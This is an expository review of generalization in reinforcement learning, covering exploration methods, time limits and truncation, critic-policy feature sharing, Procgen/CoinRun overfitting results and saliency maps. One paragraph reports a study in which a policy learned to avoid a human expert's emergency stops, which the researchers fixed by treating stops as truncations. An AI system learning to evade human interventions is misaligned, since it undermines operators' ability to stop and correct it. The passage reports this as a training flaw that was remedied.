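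Adding randomness everywhere doesn't always help. In the guessing game, when the agent is 80% sure the label is "coat", flipping a coin between the two labels loses one point on average, which is better than always answering "coat". When the agent is 99% sure, always answering "coat" is better because it loses only 0.2 points on average. The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is, and a standard bonus for random behavior doesn't adjust for that.

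The two-number example from linear control suggests that failure on new levels is partly a sound response to limited evidence rather than overfitting. That agent trained only on a level where the cue equaled the true signal, so it had no evidence about which input mattered. If it considers both equally likely, then on the level where the cue changes sign, the right action is equally likely to be k·s or −k·s. Zero minimizes the expected squared error, and the half-and-half policy outputs zero. Calling this overfitting assumes knowledge that the agent never had, such as that clouds don't matter.

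The agent's initial uncertainty is reasonable, but repeating a failed action is not. An agent with memory could push the cart one way, see whether the drift shrinks, and reverse if it doesn't. Standard training gives it little reason to learn this check, because the first push always works on the training level.

To test the argument, Ghosh and colleagues built LEEP, which trains four PPO policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes each for straying from a combined policy that keeps any action at least one of the four favors. On unseen Procgen levels, LEEP beat PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the untrained, random policy, and LEEP avoided this. An ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but did not match LEEP. Keshari's Miner network did far better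 on new levels when it sampled its actions, which also fits the argument. None of these experiments measured whether the agents' uncertainty was accurate, so they support the argument only indirectly.

### What wider exploration changed

If narrow experience is part of the problem, better exploration should help on new levels even when it doesn't improve training performance. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) tested this on a 5 × 5 grid, using a lookup table instead of a neural network so that learned visual features couldn't affect the result. The agent started in one corner during training and in another during testing. One version took random actions at a fixed rate, while the other used UCB, which adds a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried in a given square. Both quickly solved the training task.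 In 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, UCB reliably found the best route from the new corner, while random exploration did much worse, even at its best setting of 90% random actions.

Sarsa(λ), which updates its estimates along a whole run instead of one step at a time, also beat the basic method from the new corner with only simple random exploration.

For image-based games, Jiang and colleagues developed EDE, which trains several value estimates and explores where they disagree. It separates this disagreement, which more data can reduce, from the spread in returns that comes from not knowing which level the agent is in. The separation mattered, because two exploration methods that combine both kinds of uncertainty did worse than plain DQN. On unseen Procgen levels, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the strongest earlier method that acts directly on value estimates, and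 its average over the middle half of scores was more than twice QR-DQN's. Its mean score was about the same as that of IDAAC, a leading method built on PPO.

These gains don't show that EDE relies less on irrelevant scenery. Exploration can break a correlation created by the agent's own behavior, because an agent that takes many routes is in different places at the same second of different episodes, so the clock no longer predicts its position. But exploration can't break a correlation built into the level, such as a particular cloud that always hangs above a particular pit.

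Jiang and colleagues also tested EDE on Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode. After a million steps, EDE scored 11.7%, while Rainbow, the algorithm it builds on, scored 4.3% with its usual exploration. Crafter has no fixed set of training levels to overfit, so the improvement reflects faster learning across varied worlds.

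## When is a clock a shortcut, and when does an agent need one?

The Sonic timer misleads an agent, but in some tasks an agent can't act well without a clock. The difference comes from the time limits researchers put on most episodes. Without a limit, an agent stuck in a corner, or a simulated robot that never falls over, could spend all of training on a single attempt. Sending the agent back to a starting position when time runs out gives it more varied experience, but the limit also changes how much reward the agent can expect from each situation.

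### Why the same screen can have different values

Suppose an agent balances a pole and earns a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. With n steps left, its return is

1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ = 100 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return from keeping the pole balanced is 1 with one step left, 63.4 with 100 steps left and 100 with no time limit. The pole may look the same in all three cases.

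If the picture never changes, a critic that cannot see the time has to give the same estimate at every step. Suppose every episode lasts 100 steps, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99. A critic trained on complete returns settles on their average, 37.2. Many algorithms instead bootstrap, replacing the rest of the return with the critic's own estimate of the next situation. With one-step bootstrapping, the training target is 1 + 0.99v on the first 99 steps and 1 on the last, so the estimate v settles at about 50.3. Neither number is close to the true value at the start or the end of an episode.

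The error distorts the advantages that many algorithms use to train the policy. If the estimate is 37.2, the first action looks 26 points better than expected and the last one looks 36 points worse, however well the agent balanced the pole. These errors cancel on average because they don't depend on which action the agent chose, but they add a lot of noise to each update.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call this state aliasing. They observed it on a simulated pendulum with a limit of 1,000 steps. When PPO received the remaining time as an extra input, its critic quickly learned how the value declines toward the end, while the standard critic, without that input, slowly settled on a constant.

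### Limits that belong to the task

Pardo and colleagues distinguish two cases that need different remedies. In the first, the agent should do as well as possible within a fixed period, like a player in a timed match. The remaining time is then part of the state and belongs in the observation. If T is the limit, t is the number of steps so far and s′ is the next state, the critic's target is

r, if the episode ends for any reason, including the time limit

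r + γ · v(s′, T − t − 1), otherwise.

The Last Moment problem is a simple example of a task that an agent cannot master without a clock. The agent earns nothing while it stays in place, earns 1 when it jumps, and then loses 1 on every later step, so the best plan is to wait and jump on the last step.

In another task, the agent is stuck behind a queue of cars, nine slots from an exit. Staying in line moves it forward half the time, while overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. An agent with a clock learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time left. Agents without one could only learn a fixed mix of safe and dangerous moves for each position, and the mix varied with the random seed.

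Pardo and colleagues also compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, and the clock improved scores and stability on several. The standard agent often matched the agent with the clock at first, then leveled off. As an agent improves, it reaches the time limit more often, so its critic receives more conflicting targets. Without discounting, the conflict is larger, and the standard agent often failed badly.

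The clock also changed the agent's behavior. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. With episodes of 300 steps, the agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This is right if only the distance covered in 300 steps counts, but it would make a robot that has to keep going fall over.

### Limits that exist only for training

In the second case, the task has no natural end and the limit is only a convenience. The agent should then act as if the episode would continue, so the critic's target is

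r, if the task itself ended, for example because the robot fell

r + γ · v(s′), otherwise, including at the time limit.

Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. In the pole example, the target becomes 1 + 0.99v on every step, so v settles at 100, the correct value when there is no time limit.

Pardo and colleagues compared two remedies, a clock and partial-episode bootstrapping, in a small grid world where one goal gives a reward of 50, another gives 20, each move subtracts 1 and episodes last three steps. An agent with a clock goes to the closest goal if it has enough time and otherwise stays put. An agent with neither remedy always heads for the closest goal, even when it can't arrive in time, because its updates spread value to cells that are too far away to reach a goal. Under Pardo and colleagues' formula, a cell four moves from the larger goal would have a value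 of about 12, although no episode starting there could reach that goal. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always heads for the 50-point goal, which is the best plan when time is unlimited.

On Hopper, an agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In a task where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, training episodes lasted 50 steps and tests lasted 1,000, and partial-episode bootstrapping also did far better than standard PPO.

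The correct target also helped Q-learning reuse old experience. In a grid world with a 200-step limit, standard Q-learning got much worse as its replay buffer grew, but buffer size hardly mattered with the correct target. How often the time limit interrupts the agent in a given cell depends on its policy at the time, so old records are a misleading guide to how often episodes end there under its current policy.

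The method depends on a reliable estimate at the cut-off. If every episode starts from the same place, the agent may never learn what lies beyond the point where the limit stops it, so Pardo and colleagues recommend random starting positions.

### Termination and truncation in software

An algorithm can apply the right rule only if the software reports why an episode ended. OpenAI's Gym, long the standard library of reinforcement learning tasks, returned a single signal called "done" and put the reason in a side field that many users overlooked. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial". Its *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of them handled time limits correctly.

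Gym version 0.26 replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The correct target is then r + γ · (1 − terminated) · v(s′), where "terminated" is 1 if the task ended and 0 otherwise. The developers rejected designs that would have let old programs run unchanged, because those programs would have silently kept treating truncation as termination.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) illustrates the difference between termination and truncation with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as if the race continued, which is slower but safer.

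The designer has to decide whether a limit is part of the task, because the terms "termination" and "truncation" don't settle it. Towers and colleagues describe truncation as based on time and termination as based on the state. But the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* counts a time limit that is inherent to the task as a termination, and a robot that goes out of bounds as a truncation. Gymnasium's usual time limit truncates the episode and doesn't show the agent the time, so a designer who wants a timed task has to add the clock to the observation.

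The distinction between termination and truncation matters beyond time limits. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert can press an emergency stop while a policy is running. When the researchers treated each stop as a termination, the policy learned to avoid stops even though their reward was always zero, because it lost all later rewards when an episode ended early. This loss outweighed everything else the policy had learned, so its success rate collapsed. The researchers therefore recorded the stops as truncations.

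Other recent work deals with practical difficulties:

- Algorithms that reuse old experience cannot simply save the critic's estimate at the cut-off, because the critic keeps changing. The method in *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains legged robots, saves the true next observation and recomputes the estimate each time it uses that experience.
- In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), the researchers run episodes past their nominal limit until the missing rewards are too small to matter. With k extra steps, the missing part is at most r_max · γᵏ / (1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward per step. If r_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, 459 extra steps bring it below 1.
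- Evaluation has the same problem as training. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes how researchers underestimate a robot policy when they assume that every attempt that ran out of time would never have succeeded.

### A clock as an index to memorized actions

A clock in the observation can also do harm. Pardo and colleagues point out that if a task always starts in the same state and has no randomness, the best policy can rely on time alone. Such a policy, like the one the Sonic timer allowed, can be easier to learn than one that responds to what happens. In a deterministic task, adding the remaining time to the observation therefore fixes the critic's problem but also gives the policy an easy shortcut.

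An agent's behavior can depend on its clock whether it needs the clock or uses it as a shortcut, so a heatmap that highlights the timer can't distinguish the two. Changing the clock while leaving the rest of the game alone should distinguish them, because the agent's behavior should change in different ways. For example, in a 1,000-step obstacle course where an agent has good reason to take risks only near the end, changing the clock should affect how much risk the agent takes if it watches the obstacles, but when it jumps if it has memorized the timing.

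- **Freeze the clock halfway through.** The first agent should keep clearing obstacles but never make its final dash. The second should keep repeating the action it learned for that moment.
- **Shift the clock forward by 20 steps.** The first agent should start its dash 20 steps early. The second should make every jump 20 steps early and land in the first pit.
- **Hide the clock.** The first agent should lose some skill near the end, and the second should lose nearly everything. A blank box is also an unfamiliar image that may disturb the network, so a fair test would blank out an equally large area elsewhere for comparison.

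A related test holds the agent still for the first 20 steps without changing the clock. Every obstacle then arrives late relative to the clock, so only the agent that watches the obstacles can adapt.

When the clock affects behavior during an episode is also informative. In the pole example, the value with 500 steps left is 99.3, against 100 with no limit, so a clock should make almost no difference before then. An agent whose actions follow the clock at step 200 of a 1,000-step episode is probably using it as an index. In the queue of cars, though, the deadline can matter from the first move. These tests should measure the agent's actions separately from the critic's estimate, because the estimate should change with the clock whenever the limit is real.

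*Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports experiments that resemble the shift test. Robot policies were trained on observations taken every 0.1 seconds, then tested on other schedules. If a policy only counts observations, its clock runs too fast or too slow when the schedule changes. The tasks require a sense of time. In one of them, for example, the robot has to intercept a target after it disappears from view. Averaged over tasks and schedules, a policy whose memory tracks measured time succeeded 77.5% of the time, against 62.1% for the best alternative that also received the measured intervals. With a second base model, π0.5, the difference was smaller, at 73.3% against 66.8%. Since both designs received the measured intervals, these results show that how a policy uses a clock matters, as well as whether it has one.

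Other groups are testing when a clock helps. The experiments in *Chronos Policy* (2026) include picking objects from a conveyor belt whose speed varies, and six ordinary manipulation tasks that check whether a time input hurts performance when timing matters little. Training also randomizes timing, which should make a fixed schedule less useful. *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a robot policy by Jia and Chen that takes the remaining time as input, so an operator can change the robot's pace after training.

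### How the critic can bring level-specific features into the policy

Even when the screen shows no clock, the critic may be able to predict value better by using other features that correlate with time. Pardo and colleagues suggest that agents without a clock often do reasonably well partly because they observe such features, for example the distance covered. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that these substitutes can make a policy fail on new levels.

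Their main example is Ninja, a platform game in the Procgen suite where the goal is always to the right and reaching it gives a reward of 10. Two levels begin with the same scene in different colors. A trained PPO agent finishes the first in 24 steps and the second in 50. The right action is the same in both, but the first level has a higher value because the agent discounts its reward over fewer steps. To predict this difference, the critic has to recognize the level, for example by learning that a black background means a short level and a blue one a long level. When the policy and the critic share an encoder, the policy receives these features too.

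With the discount factor of 0.999 that Raileanu and Fergus used, the two levels are worth about 9.76 and 9.51. The difference is small, so memorizing backgrounds to predict length alone would reduce the critic's error only slightly. Differences in how often the agent fails on each level may matter more. But the critic did learn something about length. On one Ninja level, the value estimate of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line as the agent approached the goal, while that of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not.

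Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents with larger critic errors did better on new levels. They take this as evidence that accurate value estimates hurt generalization in a shared network. This evidence is weak because more training levels would make values harder to memorize and policies more general even if neither effect caused the other.

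Raileanu and Fergus's first method, DAAC, uses separate networks for the policy and the critic. They say earlier attempts that only separated the networks trained poorly, because the policy's learning signal is too sparse and noisy to produce good visual features. DAAC therefore also trains the policy network to predict the advantage of each action. Advantages compare actions from the same point, so most of the effect of the remaining steps cancels out.

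Their second method, IDAAC, also tries to remove time from the policy's features. A small network, the discriminator, receives the features of two observations from the same episode and predicts which came first. The encoder is trained to keep the discriminator as uncertain as possible. If this works, the features no longer reveal how far the episode has progressed.

Raileanu and Fergus trained each method on 200 levels of every Procgen game. On a scale where PPO scores 100, the averages were:

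| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-DrAC (image augmentation) | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG (separate networks, with value information added to the policy network in a later phase) | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the training levels and IDAAC on new ones. The results support separate networks more strongly than they support removing time from the features, because the discriminator raised the score on new levels by only 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of about 6 between runs. In Ninja, the game that motivated the method, IDAAC scored 8.9 in training and 6.8 on new levels, while PPO scored 7.3 and 5.9. IDAAC scored higher on both but had a larger generalization gap. The largest gains were in other games, such as Plunder, where the score on new levels rose from 5.2 to 23.3.

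Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that ignoring the number of remaining steps will not help in every task. In the Last Moment problem, doing so would remove the only information the policy needs.

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information a network's features carry about the identity of the training level (their mutual information). When the policy and critic had separate networks, the policy's features carried 20% less of this information than a shared network's features, and the critic's carried 35% more. Separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity does not explain the improvement.

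These measurements support Raileanu and Fergus's claim that sharing a network between the policy and the value function is harmful, but not their claim that advantage prediction is needed. In the experiments by Garcin and colleagues, separate networks improved PPO without advantage prediction, and adding it made no noticeable difference. Separation also increased the value information in the policy's features by 37%, so this information is not always harmful. Garcin and colleagues conclude that it helps the policy when it holds across levels and hurts when it is specific to one level.

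They also prove that the generalization gap is at most √(2D² · I / |L|), where I is the information the policy's features carry about the level, |L| is the number of training levels and D is the width of the range of possible values. With 200 levels, features that identify the level exactly have I = ln 200 ≈ 5.3, so the gap is at most about 23% of D. Reducing I by 20% lowers this limit by only about a tenth, so the theorem alone doesn't explain how much separate networks help.

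If the critic needs to know the level but the policy does not, training can give that information to the critic alone. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* by giving the critic a number that identifies each training level. They explain the benefit using two levels that look the same to the critic. In the easy level, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0.9. In the hard level, they earn 0.2 and 0. As the policy improves, a shared critic's estimate approaches 0.6, the average of 1 and 0.2. The wrong action in the easy level then looks 0.3 better than expected, and the right action in the hard level looks 0.4 worse. The pole example has the same fault, except that the missing information is the time instead of the level.

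Liu and colleagues' two versions of the informed critic improved the average score on 600 new levels of each Procgen game by 21.2% and 40.8%. The gain may depend partly on a weak baseline. The shared critic scored 7.96 on new StarPilot levels, while PPO scored 24.9 in experiments by Raileanu and Fergus, although the two groups may have used different difficulty settings. When a time limit exists only for training, a clock could probably also go to the critic alone, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. When they gave the level number to the policy too, its scores on BipedalWalker, a simulated walking task, collapsed on both the training terrains and new ones.

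## What do procedurally generated levels show about visual overfitting?

An agent can learn to recognize a level by its background only if it plays that level many times. Procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from random numbers, lets researchers choose how many levels an agent trains on and measure how well it then performs on new ones.

### From a seed to a level

A seed is a whole number that sets the starting point of a random number generator. The same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers, so a program that uses the generator for every choice places the same pits, enemies and scenery each time. Each seed therefore identifies one level, so researchers can separate training levels from test levels by splitting the seeds. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses seeds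 0 to 199 for Procgen's usual 200 training levels and starts the test levels at seed 200.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built the platform game CoinRun on this principle. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are saws, pacing enemies and chasms, all of them fatal. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. An episode ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. The generator picks one of three difficulty settings, then the number of sections, their size and the frequency of obstacles.

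The agent sees a 64 × 64 color image centered on the character. In this first version, two small squares in the top left corner also showed the character's speed, and agents learned fastest with them. The squares were useful to the agent, unlike Sonic's timer, which appears in the same corner.

### How many levels CoinRun takes

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited set. The agents with unlimited levels saw about two million of them, drawn from some 4.3 billion possible seeds, so they almost certainly never saw the test levels during training. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

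| Training levels | NatureCNN, training | NatureCNN, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of them but failed a third of new levels. For the IMPALA network, the gap in success rate between training and new levels fell below two percentage points at 4,000 training levels. The NatureCNN network needed 16,000, and its gap narrowed partly because it got worse at the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues write that IMPALA beat NatureCNN on new levels for every training set, but the two tied at 100 levels, and IMPALA pulled ahead only when it had more varied levels to learn from.

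Cobbe and colleagues then tried the usual remedies for overfitting, training on 500 levels. A deeper and wider IMPALA did better still, though enlarging it further brought smaller gains. Penalizing large weights reduced the generalization gap, and dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training, reduced it less. Batch normalization, which rescales the outputs of each layer, also helped, as did covering parts of the image with randomly colored rectangles. Combining the rectangles, batch normalization and the weight penalty worked only slightly better than using one of them, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that all three address similar causes.

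Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these. This fits the idea that an agent's own habits create false correlations. However, the agents with extra randomness also trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with the weight penalty.

### Sixteen games

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen, including CoinRun. In every game, the seed determines the background and artwork as well as the layout. Like almost all Atari games, these games are deterministic. Even the "random" choices of the enemies in Chaser, a game similar to Pac-Man, depend only on the level's seed. An agent that recognizes a level can therefore replay what worked there before.

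Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents overfit strongly to the small sets, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games the training score rose as levels were added beyond a certain number, whereas in supervised learning it usually falls as the dataset grows. The clearest example is in the CoinRun paper, where the training score on a harder variant with many coins was 14.0 with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 16.0 with unlimited levels. The score on new levels rose steadily from 2.2 to 15.9. The explanation in both papers is that easy levels serve as practice for hard ones, and a larger set contains more of both.

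Doubling or quadrupling the channels in the IMPALA network also made agents learn faster and do better on new levels, while the small NatureCNN almost completely failed to train.

In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues had agents play the same levels in the same order, moving on only after finishing each one. In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels. Shuffling the order at test time showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Cobbe and colleagues think that adding video backgrounds or random delays to a fixed game addresses the problem only superficially, because the agent still repeatedly meets nearly identical situations.

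### Sixteen networks on 100 levels

Song and colleagues trained 16 network designs, most of them borrowed from image classification, on 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen reached the maximum training score of 10.0, and the other three reached 9.0. On new levels, their scores ranged from 2.5 to 6.5, rounded to the nearest half point.

| Network | Training | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
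| Inception-v4, ShakeShake | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| IMPALA-LARGE with batch normalization | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152 | 10.0 | 5.5, 5.0, 5.5 |
| AlexNet, CifarNet | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| VGG-A, VGG-16 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Relational Memory Core (attention on raw pixels) | 9.0 | 2.5 |

Training scores barely predicted which network would do well on new levels. Depth alone didn't predict it either, since tripling the layers of a ResNet made no difference. The networks also received images of different sizes (32 × 32 or 224 × 224, depending on the design), so architecture wasn't the only difference between them.

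These scores look worse when compared with that of a policy that can't see the game, which Procgen uses as the zero of its scale. In CoinRun, this blind policy scored 5 out of 10, which means that about half the levels can be won without looking. The game changed slightly between the two studies, so the comparison is rough, but AlexNet and VGG appear to have done worse on new levels than the blind policy, and most of the others were barely better than it.

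Song and colleagues infer from the attention network's failure that CoinRun mainly tests whether a network learns good visual features, not whether it can reason about objects. The inference is shaky because a network that handles raw pixels badly may fail for different reasons than the other networks do.

### Changing backgrounds and levels separately

These gaps may not show visual overfitting, because a new CoinRun level changes the positions of pits and enemies as well as the background. Song and colleagues point out that the dynamics differ from level to level. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020) similarly distinguishes Procgen, where the task itself varies, from benchmarks that change only how the task looks.

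A large gap between performance on training levels and new levels can appear even when there is little visual detail. The CoinRun paper also includes RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it, and each cell is a wall, an empty space, the goal or the agent. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap was still 15 points with 8,000 training mazes, and it took 64,000 to bring it down to one point. In CoinRun, IMPALA's gap was under one point with 8,000 levels. The maze agents needed memory and the mazes could be large, so the two games aren't equally hard, but RandomMazes needed more training levels than CoinRun despite its simpler visuals.

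Curves of the generalization gap against the number of training levels can't show whether agents overfit to visuals or to layouts, because both explanations predict that the gap shrinks with more levels. Suppose a game picks one of ten backgrounds at random for each level. With 200 levels, about 20 share each background. By chance alone, the average length of those 20 will differ from the overall average by about 0.22 standard deviations (1/√20), and a critic can exploit that difference. With 10,000 levels, the difference shrinks to about 0.03. But the agent also sees far more arrangements of pits in 10,000 levels, which should narrow the gap too.

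Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to separating visual overfitting from overfitting to level layouts. They trained PPO on 200 levels of each game with a single background and, in some games, a single wall or enemy design. They tested the agents on the same levels with new backgrounds, and on new levels with the old background. The last column of the table below gives the Procgen score for a policy whose observations are hidden.

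| Game | Training | Same levels, new backgrounds | New levels, same background | Hidden observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 12.4 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 2 |
| CoinRun | 9.6 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 5 |
| Ninja | 9.8 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Jumper | 9.0 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 3 |
| FruitBot | 29.8 | 10.8 | 28.3 | −1.5 |
| Chaser | 5.6 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| BigFish | 14.1 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Dodgeball | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
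| Maze | 9.8 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 5 |
| Heist | 9.0 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Plunder | 7.2 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.5 |

In the four platform games at the top, the agents had nearly mastered the levels, but with a new background they scored about as well as if they couldn't see. New layouts lowered their scores much less. Heist, where the agent must find keys in a maze to reach a gem, showed the opposite pattern. Its score fell from 9.0 to 4.1 with new layouts and the same background, so a large gap there doesn't require unfamiliar backgrounds.

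The platform-game experiment doesn't show that visual overfitting dominates. Agents trained with only one background, which couldn't correlate with anything, so it was never a spurious cue and the new backgrounds were simply unfamiliar. The new backgrounds were also harder to play against, which explains part of the drop in score. In CoinRun, agents trained on them scored only 7.1, so more than half of the fall from 9.6 to 5.5 would remain even after training on the new backgrounds.

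In the standard setup, training levels have varied backgrounds, and new levels draw on the same pool. Ko and Ok took agents trained with this variety in three games and tested them on backgrounds from a different family of games. Scores fell from 8.6 to 7.0 in Climber, from 8.6 to 6.9 in Jumper and from 7.5 to 6.3 in Ninja. These losses of 16% to 20% are much smaller than the 61% to 84% for the agents trained on a single background. Ordinary test levels don't use backgrounds from another family, so unfamiliar backgrounds in themselves probably account for little of the usual gap between training and test scores in these three games. A background that happened to appear with short levels in training could still mislead the agent, and this test doesn't isolate that effect.

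The remedies point to two separate problems as well. Ko and Ok found that randomizing colors with a random filter roughly doubled scores on new backgrounds and lowered them on new levels. Random cropping raised scores on new levels by up to 80% and slightly lowered them on new backgrounds. (The two averages cover different sets of games, with only Heist and Maze in both.)

These results don't measure how much of the ordinary Procgen generalization gap is visual, and the literature seems to have no such measurement. To get one, researchers could train an agent on the standard 200 levels, then test it on the same levels redrawn with backgrounds and artwork picked at random again from the usual pool. The drop in performance on the redrawn levels, divided by the drop on entirely new levels, would be a first estimate.

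Newer benchmarks control visual appearance this tightly, but in other tasks. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) changes one visual factor at a time. In one comparison, the success rate fell from 0.86 to 0.32 when the layout changed from cyan to red. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) likewise holds a navigation problem fixed while varying each aspect of its appearance.

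The gap can also miss a shortcut entirely, because it reflects only reliance on cues that change between training and test levels. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that runs right earns the same reward on every level as one that looks for the coin, whether it trained on 100 levels or two million. Later researchers tested this by moving the coin. IMPALA's near-zero gap at 16,000 levels shows that the agent handles new CoinRun levels, but not which cues it uses.

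### Does the gap persist?

The gains from 2025 and 2026 are real but hard to combine. Trumpp and colleagues, who averaged features, and Liu and colleagues, who used informed critics, each report percentage gains over their own baseline, so neither figure measures how far test scores remain below training scores.

Keshari measured this directly, though with ordinary PPO agents rather than record-setting ones. After 25 million steps on 200 Heist levels, the agents scored 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on new ones. A solved level scores 10 and a failed one 0, so they solved about 69% of the training levels and 30% of the new ones. Random button presses scored 3.15 on the new levels, so the agents had no measurable advantage over chance there. An earlier set of agents, trained for 8 million steps, scored 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on new ones. Nearly all of the improvement in the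 longer runs was on the training levels, though those runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so training time may not be the only cause.

A gap of zero can be just as uninformative, because overfitting may appear only later in training. Keshari's StarPilot agents had a gap of −0.23, indistinguishable from zero, after 8 million steps and a gap of 2.11 after 25 million.

Small differences between methods can also be unreliable. Procgen draws new test levels each time unless the researcher fixes the draw. When Keshari compared two encoders on new Heist levels with three different draws, the p-value for the same trained networks ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the results supported a claim of improvement depended on the draw. Of the eleven earlier Procgen codebases in Keshari's audit that test on unseen levels, six report an average collected while the policy was still changing,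 so their scores do not measure the performance of any single agent.

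## Can saliency and attention maps show what an agent relies on?

Test scores can show that an agent fails on new levels, but not which part of the screen misled it. Researchers usually look for that part with a saliency map. In Sonic, the map highlighted the timer, and Song and colleagues then ran experiments on the scoreboard. Most published claims about agents rely on the map without follow-up experiments.

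### Four ways to make a map

For each pixel, a gradient map shows how fast one output of the network, such as the critic's estimate, would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. The saliency of pixel p is ∂y/∂x_p, where y is the output and x_p is the pixel's brightness. Gradient maps take little compute because one backward pass through the network covers every pixel. But they can miss a rule with a threshold because they measure only the effect of tiny changes. If an agent jumps whenever the clock is past 14 seconds, a slight change to the digits at 20 seconds doesn't affect the output, so the gradient there is close to zero even though the clock controls the jump.

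Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, raise another problem, which is that the change a gradient describes may not resemble anything the game could draw. They proposed blurring one small patch at a time and recording how much the output moves. Let I be the current frame and A(I) a blurred copy of it. The mask M(i, j) contains numbers between 0 and 1 that peak at pixel (i, j) and fade out over several pixels. The altered frame is

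Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I) ⊙ M(i, j),

where ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. This is the original frame with a soft smudge at (i, j). The saliency of that spot is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(Φ(I, i, j))‖²,

where π_u(I) is the list of raw scores, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. For the critic, the formula is half the squared change in the value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues calculate S for every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 × 80 frame needs about 256 smudged copies.

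Suppose an agent with two actions gives them scores of 2 and 0.5, and smudging the ball changes the scores to 1 and 1. The ball's saliency is ½(1² + 0.5²) = 0.625. If smudging a cloud only lowers the first score to 1.9, the cloud's saliency is 0.005. But the action probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so a smudge that raised both scores by 1 would have a saliency of 1, more than the ball's, without changing the policy. Greydanus and colleagues used the raw scores because these gave sharper maps.

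They chose blur over a gray square because a square adds edges and colors of its own. But blurring can't remove a flat color, since the blurred copy has the same color. A blur map could therefore fail to show that a critic recognizes short levels by their plain black background.

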